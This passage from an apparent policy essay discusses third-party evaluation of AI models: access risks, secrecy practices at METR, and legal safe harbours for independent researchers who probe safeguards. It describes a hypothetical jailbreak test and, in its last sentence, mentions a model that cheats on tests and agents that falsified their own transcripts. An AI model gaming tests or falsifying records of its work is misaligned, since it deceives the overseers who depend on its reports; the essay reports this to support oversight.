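Developers have serious reasons to resist wider access. Charnock and colleagues explain that some kinds of access would let an evaluator work out a model's size and design from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. An evaluator that could retrain a model or study its safety filters would learn how to get around the filters. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators' access also takes staff time, and the staff may have no experience of doing it.

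The same paper argues that companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. Evaluators can study some of a model's internal workings through a controlled connection, without holding a copy of the model. They can use accounts that expire automatically, or read documents in a supervised room. Common standards would also save staff time by leaving companies and evaluators fewer terms to negotiate.

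Some of the most promising technical methods are still immature. Brundage and colleagues describe a system that protects both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets during a test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, has published a paper on the security risks of third-party access and the controls that could reduce them. Google, itself an AI developer, helped pay for this research on how much access developers can safely give.

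Evaluators can reduce the risk themselves. METR enforces its secrecy rules with software that shows an unreleased model's answers only to the researchers testing it. Staff also practise answering awkward questions. They learn that even denying access to a model can reveal something, because people may draw conclusions from what METR doesn't deny.

These precautions limit what the public can learn. Under METR's policy, staff should comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company is close to a certain capability. The rule is sensible, because a casual remark from someone who has seen unreleased models could give away a secret. But some of the people who know most about these models can therefore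 say little about them outside formal reports, which makes the terms for publishing those reports more important.

Most of these objections are about access, and a right to approve reports does little to address them, because an evaluator that wanted to steal a model or sell its secrets would not send the developer a draft first. A right to approve can keep an honest evaluator from publishing a secret by mistake, but so can a right to redact.

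### Protection for uninvited researchers

Researchers who test a product without the developer's help don't need to negotiate publication terms. They can choose their own questions, and the company has no contractual right to see a draft. If sponsored evaluators had to accept narrow questions or an approval clause, these outsiders may be the only people who can publish a finding the company dislikes.

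But these researchers usually depend on an ordinary account, which the company can close. Suppose a researcher sends a model 2,000 requests designed to get past its safeguards, and 140 succeed. The company closes the researcher's account for breaking its terms of use and announces a fix. The researcher can publish the 7% failure rate but can't find out whether the fix worked. If the company also threatens to sue, a university may advise against publishing at all.

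*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. It found that teams that designed their own work had at most partial independence if they didn't control the computing power, funding and model access they depended on. The sample is small, and many of the teams faced shortages that a rich university would not, but a supplier that can withdraw access poses the same problem everywhere.

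A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. They also need a promise that the company won't close their accounts because of the research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for such protections. In her keynote there, Rumman Chowdhury criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

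Companies can fairly object that an attacker could claim to be a researcher, since the two may send a model the same requests. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established good practice, and would avoid a liability gap, in which someone suffers harm and nobody is responsible. The rules could, for example, require researchers to stop once they had shown that an attack worked, to leave other people's data alone and to report the weakness before publishing it. The company would still need a way to tell who was following the rules. Researchers could register their accounts in advance, but if the company ran the register, it could turn away its critics.

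The EU code contains a limited version of this protection. Signatories promise not to take legal action or retaliate by technical means against independent evaluators who help to monitor models after release, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. One rule is to follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses, under which the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. It can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase a serious risk. The promise covers evaluators who receive access under the code, so a researcher who never applied for access may not be protected.

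No safe harbour would let uninvited researchers test an unreleased model or read a company's incident records. Once GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, for example, they could have shown that it cheats on tests, but they could not have shown that OpenAI's agents had falsified their own transcripts.
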